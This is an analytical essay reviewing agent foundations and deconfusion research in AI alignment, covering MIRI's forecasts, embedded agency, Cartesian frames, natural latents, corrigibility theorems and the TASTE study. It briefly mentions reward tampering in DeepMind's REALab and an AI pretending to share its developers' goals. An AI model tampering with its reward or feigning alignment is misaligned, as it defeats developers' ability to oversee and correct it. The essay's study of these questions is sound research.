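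The number of definitions seems to have mattered much less. One counterexample was enough to show that the primitive recursive functions don't include every computable function, and most of the later definitions of computability arrived after Turing had settled the matter. Euler had a concept that Descartes lacked because nobody had yet thought to define it. Of the histories here, only that of polyhedra looks much like what defenders of competing definitions have in mind, and Lakatos's account of it is tidier than what actually happened.

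None of this shows how often rival definitions lead to a clear concept. Calculating that would require a list of every idea that people have tried to define in several ways, including the forgotten ones. No such list exists, and the famous cases are a biased sample. The answer would also depend on when the historian looked. Turing's paper came eight years after Hilbert and Ackermann's book, but modern topology came well over a century after Euler's formula. A historian writing in 1850 might have counted the attempts to define polyhedra as a failure.

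Even a finished case can count as a success or a failure, depending on the aim. The debate over "polyhedron" succeeded if the aim was to find out which shapes satisfy Euler's formula, but failed if it was to agree on what the word means. The debate over "species" has also failed to produce an agreed meaning, though it is a partial success on de Queiroz's account.

A historian would then have to decide which cases resemble the study of agents. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter on *Agent foundations*, regarded it as an open question whether the study of agents would turn out like the theory of computation or like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe much of the behaviour. Aysja's argument from expected value has the same difficulty, because a rare but enormous success justifies the effort only if it is not too rare, and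 nobody knows how rare it is.

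## What has deconfusion research produced since 2018?

In March 2018, eight months before Soares's update, Scott Garrabrant forecast how much progress MIRI would make that year in five research areas. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* gives his forecasts on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and *2018 in Review* (2019) gives his later scores.

| Area | What researchers wanted to understand | Forecast | Score |
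|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How an agent can compare the actions open to it | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How an agent can model a world that is larger than it and contains it | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How to build a capable agent that people can trust with a task | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How to stop parts of a system from pursuing aims of their own | 2 | 2 |
| Other | Remaining alignment problems | 2 | 2 |

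Three areas fell short of expectations and none exceeded them. But Garrabrant scored only published work, and MIRI kept more of its research private that year than he had expected. MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict how much it would disclose.

Soares made the forecasts for 2015 to 2017. They look fairly accurate when MIRI sorts them into Garrabrant's areas, but MIRI noted that the new grouping hides some large errors. In 2016, for example, Soares expected a 1 for research on how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, but it scored 4. He expected a 3 for work on tolerating errors, but it scored 1.

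Each score mostly reflects how important people at the time judged the year's best result to be. A low score did not mean that a result would go unused. Subsystem alignment got its 2 largely for Hubinger and colleagues' paper, which had not yet come out in full, and alignment researchers now routinely use that paper's terms, such as "inner alignment" and "mesa-optimizer".

### MIRI's verdicts on its own research

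The scores also left out the private research, begun in 2017, that MIRI's leaders were most excited about. The 2019 review described this work as also aimed at deconfusion and its progress as "steady and significant". By that December, MIRI was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

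MIRI had wanted practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of small downhill steps that trains neural networks. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. This casts doubt on his 2018 claim that next steps in the new work were easy to see, because two years later the people best placed to judge that had mostly given up and couldn't tell why the work had failed.

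Soares's verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI had continued alongside the private project. But Yudkowsky and Soares later saw their past alignment research in general as a failure. Bensinger explained in his 2022 comment about trying hundreds of angles that the research had produced results, but too slowly to make a difference to human survival.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In a poll the previous autumn, its researchers' median estimate was that AI as capable as humans across the board was nine years away. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment "in time". That December, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, both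 its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

These statements are about whether researchers will solve alignment before somebody builds a dangerous system, so they provide little evidence about whether the research clarified any concepts. If a subject needs 25 years of work, nine years of good work won't be enough. Someone who expects advanced AI much later could accept everything MIRI reported and still want to fund the research. MIRI also wrote that people's technical understanding of alignment was vastly lower than the task requires, but a field can make real progress and still fall far short of what it needs.

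One reader of the January announcement thought that people could still become "substantially deconfused" within ten years. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original lines of attack, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Conceptual progress, the reader added, often looks like somebody "doing some weird thing over there" until it suddenly makes sense to everybody else, as happened with Einstein and Darwin. That may be right, but it makes it hard to tell beforehand whether research will lead to a breakthrough.

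A MIRI employee gave a more favourable verdict on agent foundations in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, after another commenter asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded. Speaking personally, the employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee did not name the ideas or say who used them, so they have to be checked one at a time. The employee also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing", but still thought it had been the right bet.

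### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, surveys what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it acts on. In the usual mathematical model, the environment is a function that takes an action and returns a result, so an agent can compare its options by working out the result of each. An agent inside the world has no such function, because its own choice is one of the facts about that world.

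One of their examples is an agent that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs about where each choice would lead. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the ten would leave it with nothing. It then takes the five, which makes "if I take the ten, I get nothing" true, because in logic an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that an agent of this kind can find such a proof even if its reasoning is sound.

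This example shows that "pick the action with the best consequences" is an incomplete instruction. An agent also needs an account of what would follow from actions it is not going to take, and ordinary logic doesn't provide one. The problem was known before the survey and still has no generally accepted solution. The survey's contribution was to present this problem and MIRI's other problems as parts of one difficulty.

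Researchers at DeepMind took up the idea in 2020 with REALab, which they described as a platform for embedded agency research in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Most test environments deliver the reward through a channel that the system can't tamper with. In REALab, objects inside the simulated world carry the feedback, so the system can tamper with it. This is a clear case of outsiders using the concept to build something, although they used the description of the problem rather than a solution.

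Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, are an attempt at part of a solution. MIRI intended them to succeed the standard model, which assumes from the start that there is an agent, an environment and a fixed channel between them. A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the world that results. For example:

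| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |
| Leave it at home | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Take it only if it rains | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Take it only if it stays dry | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |

The agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. It observes a fact if, for any two rows, there is a row that matches the first wherever the fact is true and the second wherever it is false. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella and observes whether it rains. Without the last two rows, the agent could no longer observe whether it rains.

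Garrabrant proved that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact. If it could, one of its options would be "make this false if it is true, and true if it is false", which is impossible. People had long suspected that an agent can't treat its own decision as news about the world, and Garrabrant derived this in a few lines from two definitions. Cartesian frames also let researchers draw the line between agent and environment in different places and compare the results. They are a version of Chu spaces, which mathematicians already studied. Garrabrant and the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild presented them to academic readers in 2021.

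### Time without arrows

Garrabrant's next framework, finite factored sets (2021), is about time and causation. Judea Pearl's standard theory of causation represents variables as points joined by arrows. If the only data available is on two correlated variables, the standard theory can't determine which comes first. Garrabrant's method also uses quantities that can be calculated from the two variables, such as whether they agree.

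In a simple example, a switch is on 80 per cent of the time and a lamp should match it. An unrelated fault makes the lamp disagree with the switch 10 per cent of the time, whether the switch is on or off. But the two disagree in about 3 per cent of the cases where the lamp is lit and about 31 per cent of those where it is dark. Disagreement is therefore independent of the switch but not of the lamp. Under Garrabrant's theory, this implies that the switch comes first, unless the independence is a coincidence.

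The reasoning depends on factors, which are variables that are independent of each other and together determine everything that happens. In this example, the factors are the switch and the fault. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The switch's history contains only the switch, while the lamp's contains both factors. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

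The example alone shows little advance on existing work, since Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf had used a similar asymmetry in 2010 to infer cause from effect. The more distinctive advantage is with variables calculated from other variables, such as an object's position calculated from the pixels in an image, which diagrams with arrows handle badly. Garrabrant and five co-authors, some of them from outside MIRI, developed this use in 2024 and proved a general version of a central theorem about Pearl's diagrams. They started by asking what "before" means for an agent that can predict its own choices, and ended up with mathematics that people who study causation can use for their own problems.

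### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* lists "how does abstraction work?" among the questions that he and others think alignment research has to answer. People can think about a tree without thinking about every molecule in it. Nobody knows whether an advanced AI system would use the same concepts as people, and if it didn't, it would be hard to give it a goal that mentions trees. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same concepts, because the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others.

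In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They stated several of Wentworth's results more carefully and proved them, but found that the theorems did not support the main claims. Some applied only when information survived perfectly over long distances, which real information rarely does, and none showed that different minds would learn the same abstractions. They also criticized the programme for lacking precision and experiments, and were unsure how much it would help with alignment.

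Later that year Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a more exact definition, the natural latent. A latent is a variable that people don't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. Imagine two tickets printed with the same random number, each of which also carries its own random serial code. The shared number is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** To someone who knows the number, neither ticket contains any further information about the other.
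2. **Redundancy.** Anyone can read the number off either ticket alone.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about how likely each pair of tickets is, but explain the tickets with different hidden variables, A and B. If A satisfies mediation and B satisfies redundancy, then B is a function of A. Both tickets reveal B, so any uncertainty about B that remained after learning A would be something the tickets still had in common. Mediation rules that out. In the notation of information theory, where H is uncertainty and I is shared information:

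H(B | A) ≤ I(ticket 1; ticket 2 | A) = 0

If A and B each satisfy both conditions, each one determines the other. Alice and Bob then have the same concept in different notation.

This is a good result, and it fixes some of the problems critics had raised. It covers two minds with different internal models, and some versions give error bounds for cases where the conditions hold only approximately. It doesn't show that "tree" or "human welfare" is a natural latent, or that natural latents are common. A person's height and weight, for instance, are correlated, but no quantity that can be determined from either one alone accounts for the whole correlation.

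Other people have since worked on the definition. LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page lists a post by Aram Ebtekar from October 2025 on the stability of natural latents, and several by a writer called Haru from June and July 2026, including one on approximate natural latents. Information theorists had already studied both halves of the idea in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner measured how much information can be recovered from either of two variables alone, and Aaron Wyner measured how much one must know to make them independent. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is another recent account of how to choose latent variables, with similar aims to Wentworth's. Abstraction has competing theories too, but they are precise enough for somebody to prove how they are related.

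### A year of looking for concrete problems

Published results can't show how often attempts at deconfusion fail. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes a year of mostly unsuccessful attempts. Kwa worked on a small MIRI team from September 2022 to September 2023, the last six months part-time. Soares advised the team for about one week in every six. The team set out to study the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI system's abilities might suddenly extend to new situations while its alignment does not. It then moved on to idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Kwa said the team usually examined a problem, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it within days or months.

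As Kwa understood it, Soares's method begins with two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and another that it is impossible. The researcher then works through cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict is resolved. In one exercise, about free will, a driver passing a cliff feels able to swerve off it, but could not have done so in a deterministic universe. Kwa thought this was merely a confusion about the word "could". He felt competent at analysing a conflict once he had one, but never learned how to find a promising one.

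Kwa was disappointed with the results and blamed them partly on the team's inexperience and partly on difficulties in working with Soares. Soares replied that he had agreed to mentor the team only reluctantly and with limited time, and that his own hopes were not the reason for the project.

Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, said he had learned more in the following months than at any other time in his life. He agreed that the project was a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. But he thought they had often succeeded in turning a vague worry into a concrete problem, and gave an example:

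1. He wanted a simple model of an agent that improves its beliefs without changing what its goal means.
2. He built one around a network of linked variables, so that the agent could replace part of its picture of the world with a more detailed one while its goal stayed mostly intact.
3. His colleague Peter Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence.
4. To fix that, the agent had to model its own future planning, which raised new problems.

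Gillen realized that he had independently arrived at some of the reasons for MIRI's earlier work on logical induction and on trusting one's successors. The exercise helped him think more clearly, but he said it produced no insight that was new to other people. It would count as deconfusion in Soares's sense, because Gillen ended up less confused, but the field gained very little from it. Still, he did not know where his model would lead, so his rediscovery is some evidence that the older problems are real and not just a habit of the people who study them.

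Kwa ended up doubting that early deconfusion deserves large resources. He compared AI with biology. John von Neumann had reasoned abstractly about how living things copy themselves, but X-ray images of crystals revealed the structure of DNA. Kwa thought that research on the inner workings of neural networks might likewise need more data before more theory.

The commenter aysja, who had studied neuroscience, replied that neuroscientists had collected ever finer data for a century and still understood little, because people usually need a theory to know which facts to collect. Aysja also thought Kwa's DNA story left out the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who had argued in 1944 that genes must be a kind of crystal to be stable, but one without a repeating pattern so that they could carry information. Francis Crick and James Watson both acknowledged his influence.

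Kwa accepted the point about DNA but not the conclusion about biology today. He thought clearer concepts help most when a subject is new, and biologists would probably cure cancer through experiments and engineering whether or not anyone defined "life" more sharply. He found AI hard to classify because people are still confused about agency, as they would be in a new subject, but engineers have made enormous progress without resolving that confusion.

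Aysja made a good case that theory can guide experiments. Schrödinger's argument was useful partly because it showed people what kind of molecule to look for, and Kwa's team had nothing like that. Aysja admitted that the belief in deep principles behind intelligence was a hunch, although a strong one.

### The record up to late 2026

By September 2026, LessWrong's page on agent foundations also listed a conference at Carnegie Mellon University and three papers by Vanessa Kosoy on predicting sequences. Many of the listed posts attracted almost no readers, but some of the recent work does more than add another proposal.

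One example is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel from 2020. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner spreads its belief over complete hypotheses about the world and can go badly wrong if the truth is not among them. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify that every second coin flip is fair and leave the others open. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case among the possibilities the hypothesis allows. In 2023 David Matolcsi criticized the theory for leading to a "monotonicity principle", under which an agent can't prefer that a computation not take place. Marcus Ogren posted a version without that principle in 2025. Two more papers, on infra-Bayesian decision-making and on learning from ambiguous information, appeared in machine-learning conference proceedings that year.

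*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (December 2025), also on the page, explains a result that bears directly on the definitions of "optimization". Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved it in 2000. Their theorem limits how far a controller can reduce uncertainty about the state of a system:

reduction achieved ≤ best reduction without looking + information the controller has about the system

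If ten lights are each set on or off by a coin toss, there are 1,024 equally likely patterns, or 10 bits of uncertainty. Each light has a button that reverses its state. Pressing the buttons without looking removes none of the uncertainty. To always end up with every light off, a person has to remove all 10 bits, which takes at least 10 bits of information about how the lights began. But if there is a master switch that turns everything off, a person can get the same result without looking.

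Both people earn 10 bits on Yudkowsky's score if "all off" ranks as the best outcome, but the theorem distinguishes them. The bowl that brings a ball to rest is like the master switch, because it works without any information about where the ball started. The theorem measures how narrow the range of outcomes is, not how good they are, so it is not a new definition of optimization. But it connects what a system achieves with the information it needs, a link the rival definitions had left unclear. The theorem is about 25 years old, and agent foundations researchers contributed by noticing that it applies.

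Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, has also worked on corrigibility, starting from the problem as Soares and others at MIRI posed it in 2015. He gives an agent several objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to humans at the top and the assigned task at the bottom, and proves that under certain assumptions it will let people correct it or shut it down. In a LessWrong post in December 2025, he described these results as the first formal guarantees of corrigibility. The concept began as an informal wish and now has theorems about it, though they cover the narrower meaning of the word better than the broader one.

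Some members of the field are less encouraged. In 2026 Fernand0, in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, collected some thoughts on what the subject could be, "if it turns out to be something". A connected post, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, argues that the goal is so remote that no progress makes anyone feel closer to it. It says that nobody has shown the goal to be impossible, and that instead "we simply fail, and abandon the task". The post is marked as incoherent and in the middle of a major revision.

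It proposes borrowing the structure of an argument by Immanuel Kant. Kant listed what he took to be every possible concept of God and argued that none had enough content to support a proof that God exists. Researchers could similarly list the levels at which people might define agency, and ask whether a definition at each level has enough content to prove anything useful about alignment. Computation, for example, can be defined at several levels: what a Turing machine can do in principle, how many steps a problem takes, what is practical in our universe, or what happens in a particular chip. A proof about Turing machines holds whatever the chips are made of. If every level failed for agency, researchers would have a reason to stop searching, though the list might also reveal an overlooked level to try.

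The complaint fits MIRI's private project well, since Soares gave it up without knowing whether the theory was at fault. It fits agent foundations as a whole less well, because many people have not abandoned the field and some have refuted or repaired particular ideas. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* also quotes an online discussion of "coherence". One participant wanted somebody to write a monograph listing the different properties people call coherence, work out which are equivalent and which are independent, give them better names, and explain which matter to the case that AI is dangerous.

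## Could definitions multiply without anyone becoming less confused?

In psychology, definitions have multiplied so much that researchers have started counting them. Psychologists study constructs, which are traits or states, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly, so they infer them from measures, usually questionnaires. Psychologists have named two mistakes people make about constructs. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike discussed in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley described in 1927, is assuming that two things differ because their names do.

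Research on depression is prone to the jingle fallacy. In 2017 Eiko Fried compared seven common depression questionnaires and found that they covered 52 symptoms. Only 12 per cent of the symptoms appeared in all seven, and 40 per cent appeared in just one. Two studies of "depression" can therefore be about people with rather different problems. Research on grit, meaning perseverance towards long-term goals, is prone to the jangle fallacy. Marcus Credé and colleagues pooled earlier studies in the same year and found that, after correcting for measurement error, grit correlated at about 0.84 (1 is a perfect match) with conscientiousness, a much older construct.

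Farid Anvari and colleagues (2025), in *A Fragmented Field*, used American Psychological Association databases to study this proliferation in psychology. Over about three decades, psychologists had published tens of thousands of new constructs and measures, and had hardly reused most of the measures. Some of these were surely improvements. But if psychologists had been settling on the best measures, a few should have come to dominate, and most research areas show little sign of that.

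Constructs in psychology have proliferated despite peer review, plenty of data, and the ability to check whether two constructs overlap by giving both questionnaires to the same people. If the same thing is happening on the Alignment Forum, its lack of referees can't be the whole explanation. The incentives in psychology are probably more important. A new scale carries its author's name and collects citations, while reusing someone else's scale earns much less credit. Walter Mischel observed that psychologists are also reluctant to use each other's theories.

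Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI alignment. The case that its definitions are churning therefore depends on whether the field has habits or incentives that would cause churn, and people both inside and outside it have suggested some.

### Rewards for finding fault

In a discussion about how newcomers can break into MIRI-style research, one researcher suggested that the forum rewards the wrong kind of post. In a field with no settled methods, the researcher said, you can write about what is wrong with somebody else's framework, or you can find a useful new framework and write about that. The researcher thought that nearly all the published MIRI-style work was fault-finding, and that even a polite and thoughtful forum rewards it more, as social media generally do. After about twenty such posts, a reader can tell how the next one will go. The researcher added that people in science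 and engineering try very hard to build on each other's work, while people on the forum more often pull each other down.

After giving an introductory talk on agent foundations at a university in Tokyo, one speaker had the impression that the research programmes were running fairly independently of each other. Even when somebody made progress, as on corrigibility, the speaker thought the field had no good way to build on it.

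Neither of them counted posts or compared votes. Fault-finding also can't produce a surplus of definitions by itself, because people who expected only attacks would have less reason to propose one. Definitions accumulate only if they survive criticism, and on the forum they easily can. The author can leave a criticized definition on the site, the critic can propose another, and nobody has to choose between them.

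The best reply is that some fault-finding has been very useful. Filan's post about bottle caps offered no replacement for the definitions it attacked, but it gave Hubinger and colleagues and Flint a better target. If Filan had waited until he had a definition of his own, they might never have seen the example. The problem is that nobody was responsible for saying afterwards which of the old definitions people should stop using. Psychology also suggests that rewards for novelty do more to multiply definitions than rewards for criticism, so the researcher's advice to write about new frameworks could add to the surplus.

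### A phrase that shows membership

Cole Wyeth is deeply involved in agent foundations, but he is uncomfortable with the phrase that titles his post, *We are confused about agency*. People usually use it to argue for delaying AI until somebody has done certain mathematical research. Wyeth, who labels the post as speculation, thinks the phrase also signals that the speaker belongs to the group, so it is worth asking who "we" are.

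Someone who says that "we" are confused about agency, and means everyone, needs to have read very widely, because statistics, economics, game theory and several other fields have large literatures on agency. Wyeth complains that the culture around LessWrong values cleverness over scholarship and underestimates the slow progress of academia. If "we" means humanity as a whole, some people may already understand agency well, and the remedy is to teach the others. "We" could also mean only the people who work on agent foundations. But Wyeth suspects that the argument often relies on something like the opposite claim, that the leading AI companies, unlike "us", are too confused to be trusted with superintelligence.

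The signal could cause definitions to multiply, though Wyeth doesn't say so. If admitting confusion shows that you belong, you gain little by announcing that a question is closed. You can also introduce a new definition by saying that everyone is confused, which makes comparing the definition with what economists or statisticians have already written seem unnecessary.

He is about 65 per cent confident that "confused" is the wrong word. He thinks agency is like biological life, which has some general principles and many different mechanisms, so a person can be ignorant of much of it and still have the basic concepts. He would rather people named particular confusions that matter for safety. For example, nobody knows quite what it would mean for a powerful learning system to have knowledge that people can read, or for one system to reliably let another correct it. He concedes that most established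 research programmes already concentrate on one such confusion, and that his complaint is mainly about how people talk.

One commenter thought Wyeth had misunderstood the phrase. In the commenter's view, the field does have a basic theory, expected utility maximization, which says that an agent should choose the action with the best average result, weighted by probability. Its anomalies are clues to a better theory. Before Einstein, someone could have wrongly argued that physicists weren't confused about space and time because so many equations using them made accurate predictions.

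Wyeth replied that the theory works quite well for ideal agents, but he saw no reason to expect an equally clean one for agents with limited time and memory. Another commenter answered that a theory of limited agents should turn into the ideal theory as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have to do this, but pointed out that this doesn't show such a theory exists. The Einstein comparison is also subject to the selection effect that Altair's critic complained about, since people remember the anomalies that led to relativity better than those that led nowhere.

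A third commenter, who had searched several fields for the missing understanding and mostly found nothing, gave a better defence of the phrase. One person's search proves little, but if many others also looked and found nothing, it would be reasonable to say that everyone is confused. The commenter also used Wyeth's comparison with life against him. Biologists in 1900 knew about evolution and could have said they had the basic concepts. But they knew nothing of the networks through which genes switch each other on and off, so they were still confused about something fundamental and had no way of knowing it.

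A phrase can be true and also signal membership of a group. The worry is that people will keep repeating it after it stops being true. So far, members of this group don't seem to hide bad news, since Kwa published an unflattering account of his year at MIRI and Wyeth wrote his criticism as an insider.

### Agreement that depends on vagueness

Thorndike's jingle fallacy is an honest mistake, but people can also benefit from it. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Andrew Critch, 2023) uses the term "conflationary alliance" for a group of people who agree on a claim only because they understand its key word differently. "Conscious beings deserve protection" is popular partly because each person who accepts it has a different inner process in mind. The more meanings the word has, the more people can join. Separating the meanings may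 split the alliance, so its members have a reason to resist, though Critch thinks they may do so only from habit.

The evidence comes from conversations Critch had between 2008 and 2018, mostly with academics he met as a graduate student in cognitive science, AI and mathematics. He had people talk for one to three hours about what they meant by "consciousness". He asked them to describe the processes involved in enough detail that he could in principle write a program to check whether another mind had them, and he didn't accept near-synonyms such as "awareness" or "experience". He took few notes and later reported the results from memory.

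He recalled roughly thirty conversations and 17 different answers, each given by no more than about three people. Some meant the mind's ability to examine itself, others the feeling of being awake, and others a sense of where their limbs are. When he told people about the other answers, more than 80 per cent seemed surprised. As he remembered it, all but one person said that the process they had described was valuable.

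One commenter objected that the method had produced the disagreement. They argued that "experience" and "awareness" are the most neutral ways to describe consciousness, and that once Critch had excluded them, people could only guess at a mechanism. Another commenter compared this to asking people what matter was made of before anyone had discovered atoms. Their answers would have differed wildly, even though they were all talking about the same thing. Critch replied that his method assumed consciousness is a physical process in the brain. He added that people's descriptions could have turned out to match.

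The objection is strong, because Critch would have got much the same results whether the thirty people had different things in mind or had different theories of the same thing. Still, the conversations show that people can agree on a sentence for years without discovering how differently they would explain its main word.

Critch lists "alignment" and "safety" among other words that might work this way, but he doesn't argue for either. "Optimization" is a plausible candidate too. People who agree that strong optimization is dangerous might find they agree on less than they thought if they compared their definitions.

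However, alignment researchers don't behave much like an alliance that fears being split. Critch had to push people several times before they would describe what they meant, whereas Flint published his definitions without being asked, as did Hubinger and colleagues. When Demski split "optimization" into selection and control, people used the distinction. Conflation is a bigger risk when specialists talk to everyone else. Someone who hears only that powerful AI will be a strong optimizer can't tell which definition the speaker is using.

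### A field with its own institutions

AI safety researchers have built many of their own institutions. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how they can train, get funding and publish without leaving a small community concentrated in London and around San Francisco. One funder, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article warns that people in such a community may mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can come to dominate.

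For definitions, the more direct danger is that people reinvent what others already have. Academic language researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, don't engage with the main academic venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. This is the jangle fallacy again, because a method with a new name looks like a new method.

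Agent foundations researchers have also arrived at ideas that outsiders already had, as with Cartesian frames and natural latents. But in these cases people did notice the connection, as should happen if a field is exploring, although noticing earlier would have saved time.

Transformer also gives the community's reasons for working like this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for Dovetail, says it is much easier to take on people he already knows. Peer review in computer science has also become so unreliable that a major conference had to condemn reviewers for handing the work to ChatGPT. But Hobbhahn's argument about speed is weaker for definitions than for experiments on the latest models. A definition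 of agency doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model, so waiting three months for an economist's opinion would do little harm.

Even when the community takes up an outsider's idea, the result can be confusing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, with Stuart Russell and others at Berkeley. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, and the robot has to work this out from what the human does.

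Hadfield-Menell complained on Twitter that people from LessWrong had fundamentally misread cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). He said he had meant it as a precise language for a class of alignment problems that people can probably solve, but they took it for a proposed solution to the whole alignment problem and argued that it wouldn't work. He also described an economist who posted a theoretical result of the form "if X, then Y" on LessWrong, got little response except that X was false, and gave up on the subject. He didn't name the economist, so readers couldn't look up the post.

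Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that the site had more than 100 posts on CIRL and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He said readers were responding to Russell, who had publicly presented CIRL as much closer to a solution, and that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his own view on the site. Hadfield-Menell answered that he had explained it to many LessWrong members in person, and that the paper was clear enough for anyone with some graduate training. Lawrence Chan, who knew both sides, confirmed that he had heard the explanation several times since about 2017, and regretted never having written it up. He also recalled that Rohin Shah had written on the forum that CIRL was not meant as a blueprint, apparently without much effect.

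Habryka's figures show that the community did not ignore the work, but this makes the misunderstanding harder to excuse. People wrote more than 100 posts about a piece of mathematics that anyone could look up, and they still disagreed about what it was for. Somebody needed to state prominently, at the start, which question CIRL was supposed to answer, and more attention was no substitute for that.

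### No reliable way to judge

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, gave a more general reason for concern in a 2025 essay about whether AI systems could take over alignment research. He sorted research by how people can check it. They can check some of it by seeing whether a number, such as a test score, goes up. They check ordinary science with experiments and mathematics, and have a good record of telling good work from bad. They can check what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about its claims, without ever seeing the answer. He includes in this category philosophy, forecasting the distant future, some political debates and much of the work on formalizing concepts in alignment.

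Carlsmith thinks that people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research. They make progress in philosophy, but their disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. A participant in the discussion that followed said this can keep bad ideas alive. In biology, a few people with good judgement often work out the answer early from indirect hints, then gather evidence until everyone else has to agree. In philosophy they have no such evidence to gather, so nobody can establish who had good judgement, and people with bad judgement may get promoted and hire others like themselves.

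This could explain why nobody retires definitions, even if every researcher is honest and well read. But what counts as conceptual research changes. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on some ideas that began as pure theory, such as the possibility that an AI system might only pretend to share its developers' goals. Researchers can also check proofs, so some work on definitions falls outside his category of conceptual research. However, a correct proof doesn't guarantee that its definitions are the right ones, and Wentworth's early theorems on abstraction could be proved without supporting his main claims.

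Mathematical notation can make a weak idea harder to judge. Someone who had studied French theory at college compared agent foundations with the work of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote about desire and the self in symbols and equations. Readers enjoyed decoding them like a hard puzzle and could use them to show how clever they were, but the symbols didn't help anyone predict what people would do. The critic feared that researchers on agency were also stacking theories on theories without stating their assumptions. One reader replied that the critic was accusing the field of having too little rigour and also of caring too much about it. Another asked for examples and named several researchers, including Flint, who didn't fit the description. The comparison is only a warning unless someone can point to a specific definition that works like Lacan's symbols.

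There is now some evidence about how well experts judge alignment research, though it concerns plans for experiments. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test of whether AI models can choose the better of two safety research proposals:

1. A model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them looked at each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could change their scores after talking.
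3. The test kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. With a limit on how often any proposal could appear, this left 92 pairs.
4. A model got a pair right if it preferred the same proposal as that researcher.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60 per cent, or about 55 of the 92 pairs. That is barely better than guessing, which would get 46 right on average and could easily get anywhere from 36 to 56. None of the other leading models in the study did clearly better than guessing. Fable 5 did better on pairs that answered different questions, at 69 per cent. On pairs that answered the same question, models tended to favour whichever proposal answered it more directly, against their instructions.

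Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would get 77 per cent. They compared each preferred proposal with the scores of researchers who had not joined the same discussion. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Experts are clearly ahead of the models, but somebody had found these pairs easy.

The experts did less well before the selection. Baig and colleagues report that researchers at first agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, about what they would get by tossing coins. Discussion alone didn't help, and afterwards their agreement with people outside the conversation was 49 per cent. It rose to 68 per cent only where a researcher had discussed the proposals and still felt strongly confident. If readers of the forum are no better at this, their votes will do little to separate good proposals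 from bad ones.

A commenter on *TASTE* thought that both the experts and the models had too little to work with. The commenter estimated that each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. That is hardly enough time to form a considered opinion, and recordings of the discussions suggest that haste caused some errors. In 17 per cent of the disagreements, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal.

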